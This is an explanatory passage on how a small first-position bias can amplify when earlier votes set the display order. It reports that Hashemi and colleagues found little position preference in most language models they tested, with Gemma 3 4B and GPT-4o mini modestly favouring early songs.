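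A small preference for the top of a list can become important when earlier votes determine the order. Suppose many voters choose in turn between X and Y, and each sees the current leader first, with ties in random order. On content alone, each voter would pick X 52% of the time, but being listed first adds 5 percentage points to an option's chance and being listed second subtracts 5. X therefore gets 57% of new votes while it leads, but Y gets 53% while it leads, so an early lead for Y tends to grow. About 30% of the time, Y eventually stays ahead for good, even though it is the worse option. If each voter saw a fresh random order instead, the position effect would cancel out and X would almost certainly win a long vote.

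Hashemi and colleagues infer that such amplification is possible but did not test it. When the order was random, most of their models chose about equally often from all 48 positions, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured the early ones. They suggest an experiment that lists the least popular songs first, so that a preference for early positions would work against the most popular songs while a response to popularity would still favour them.
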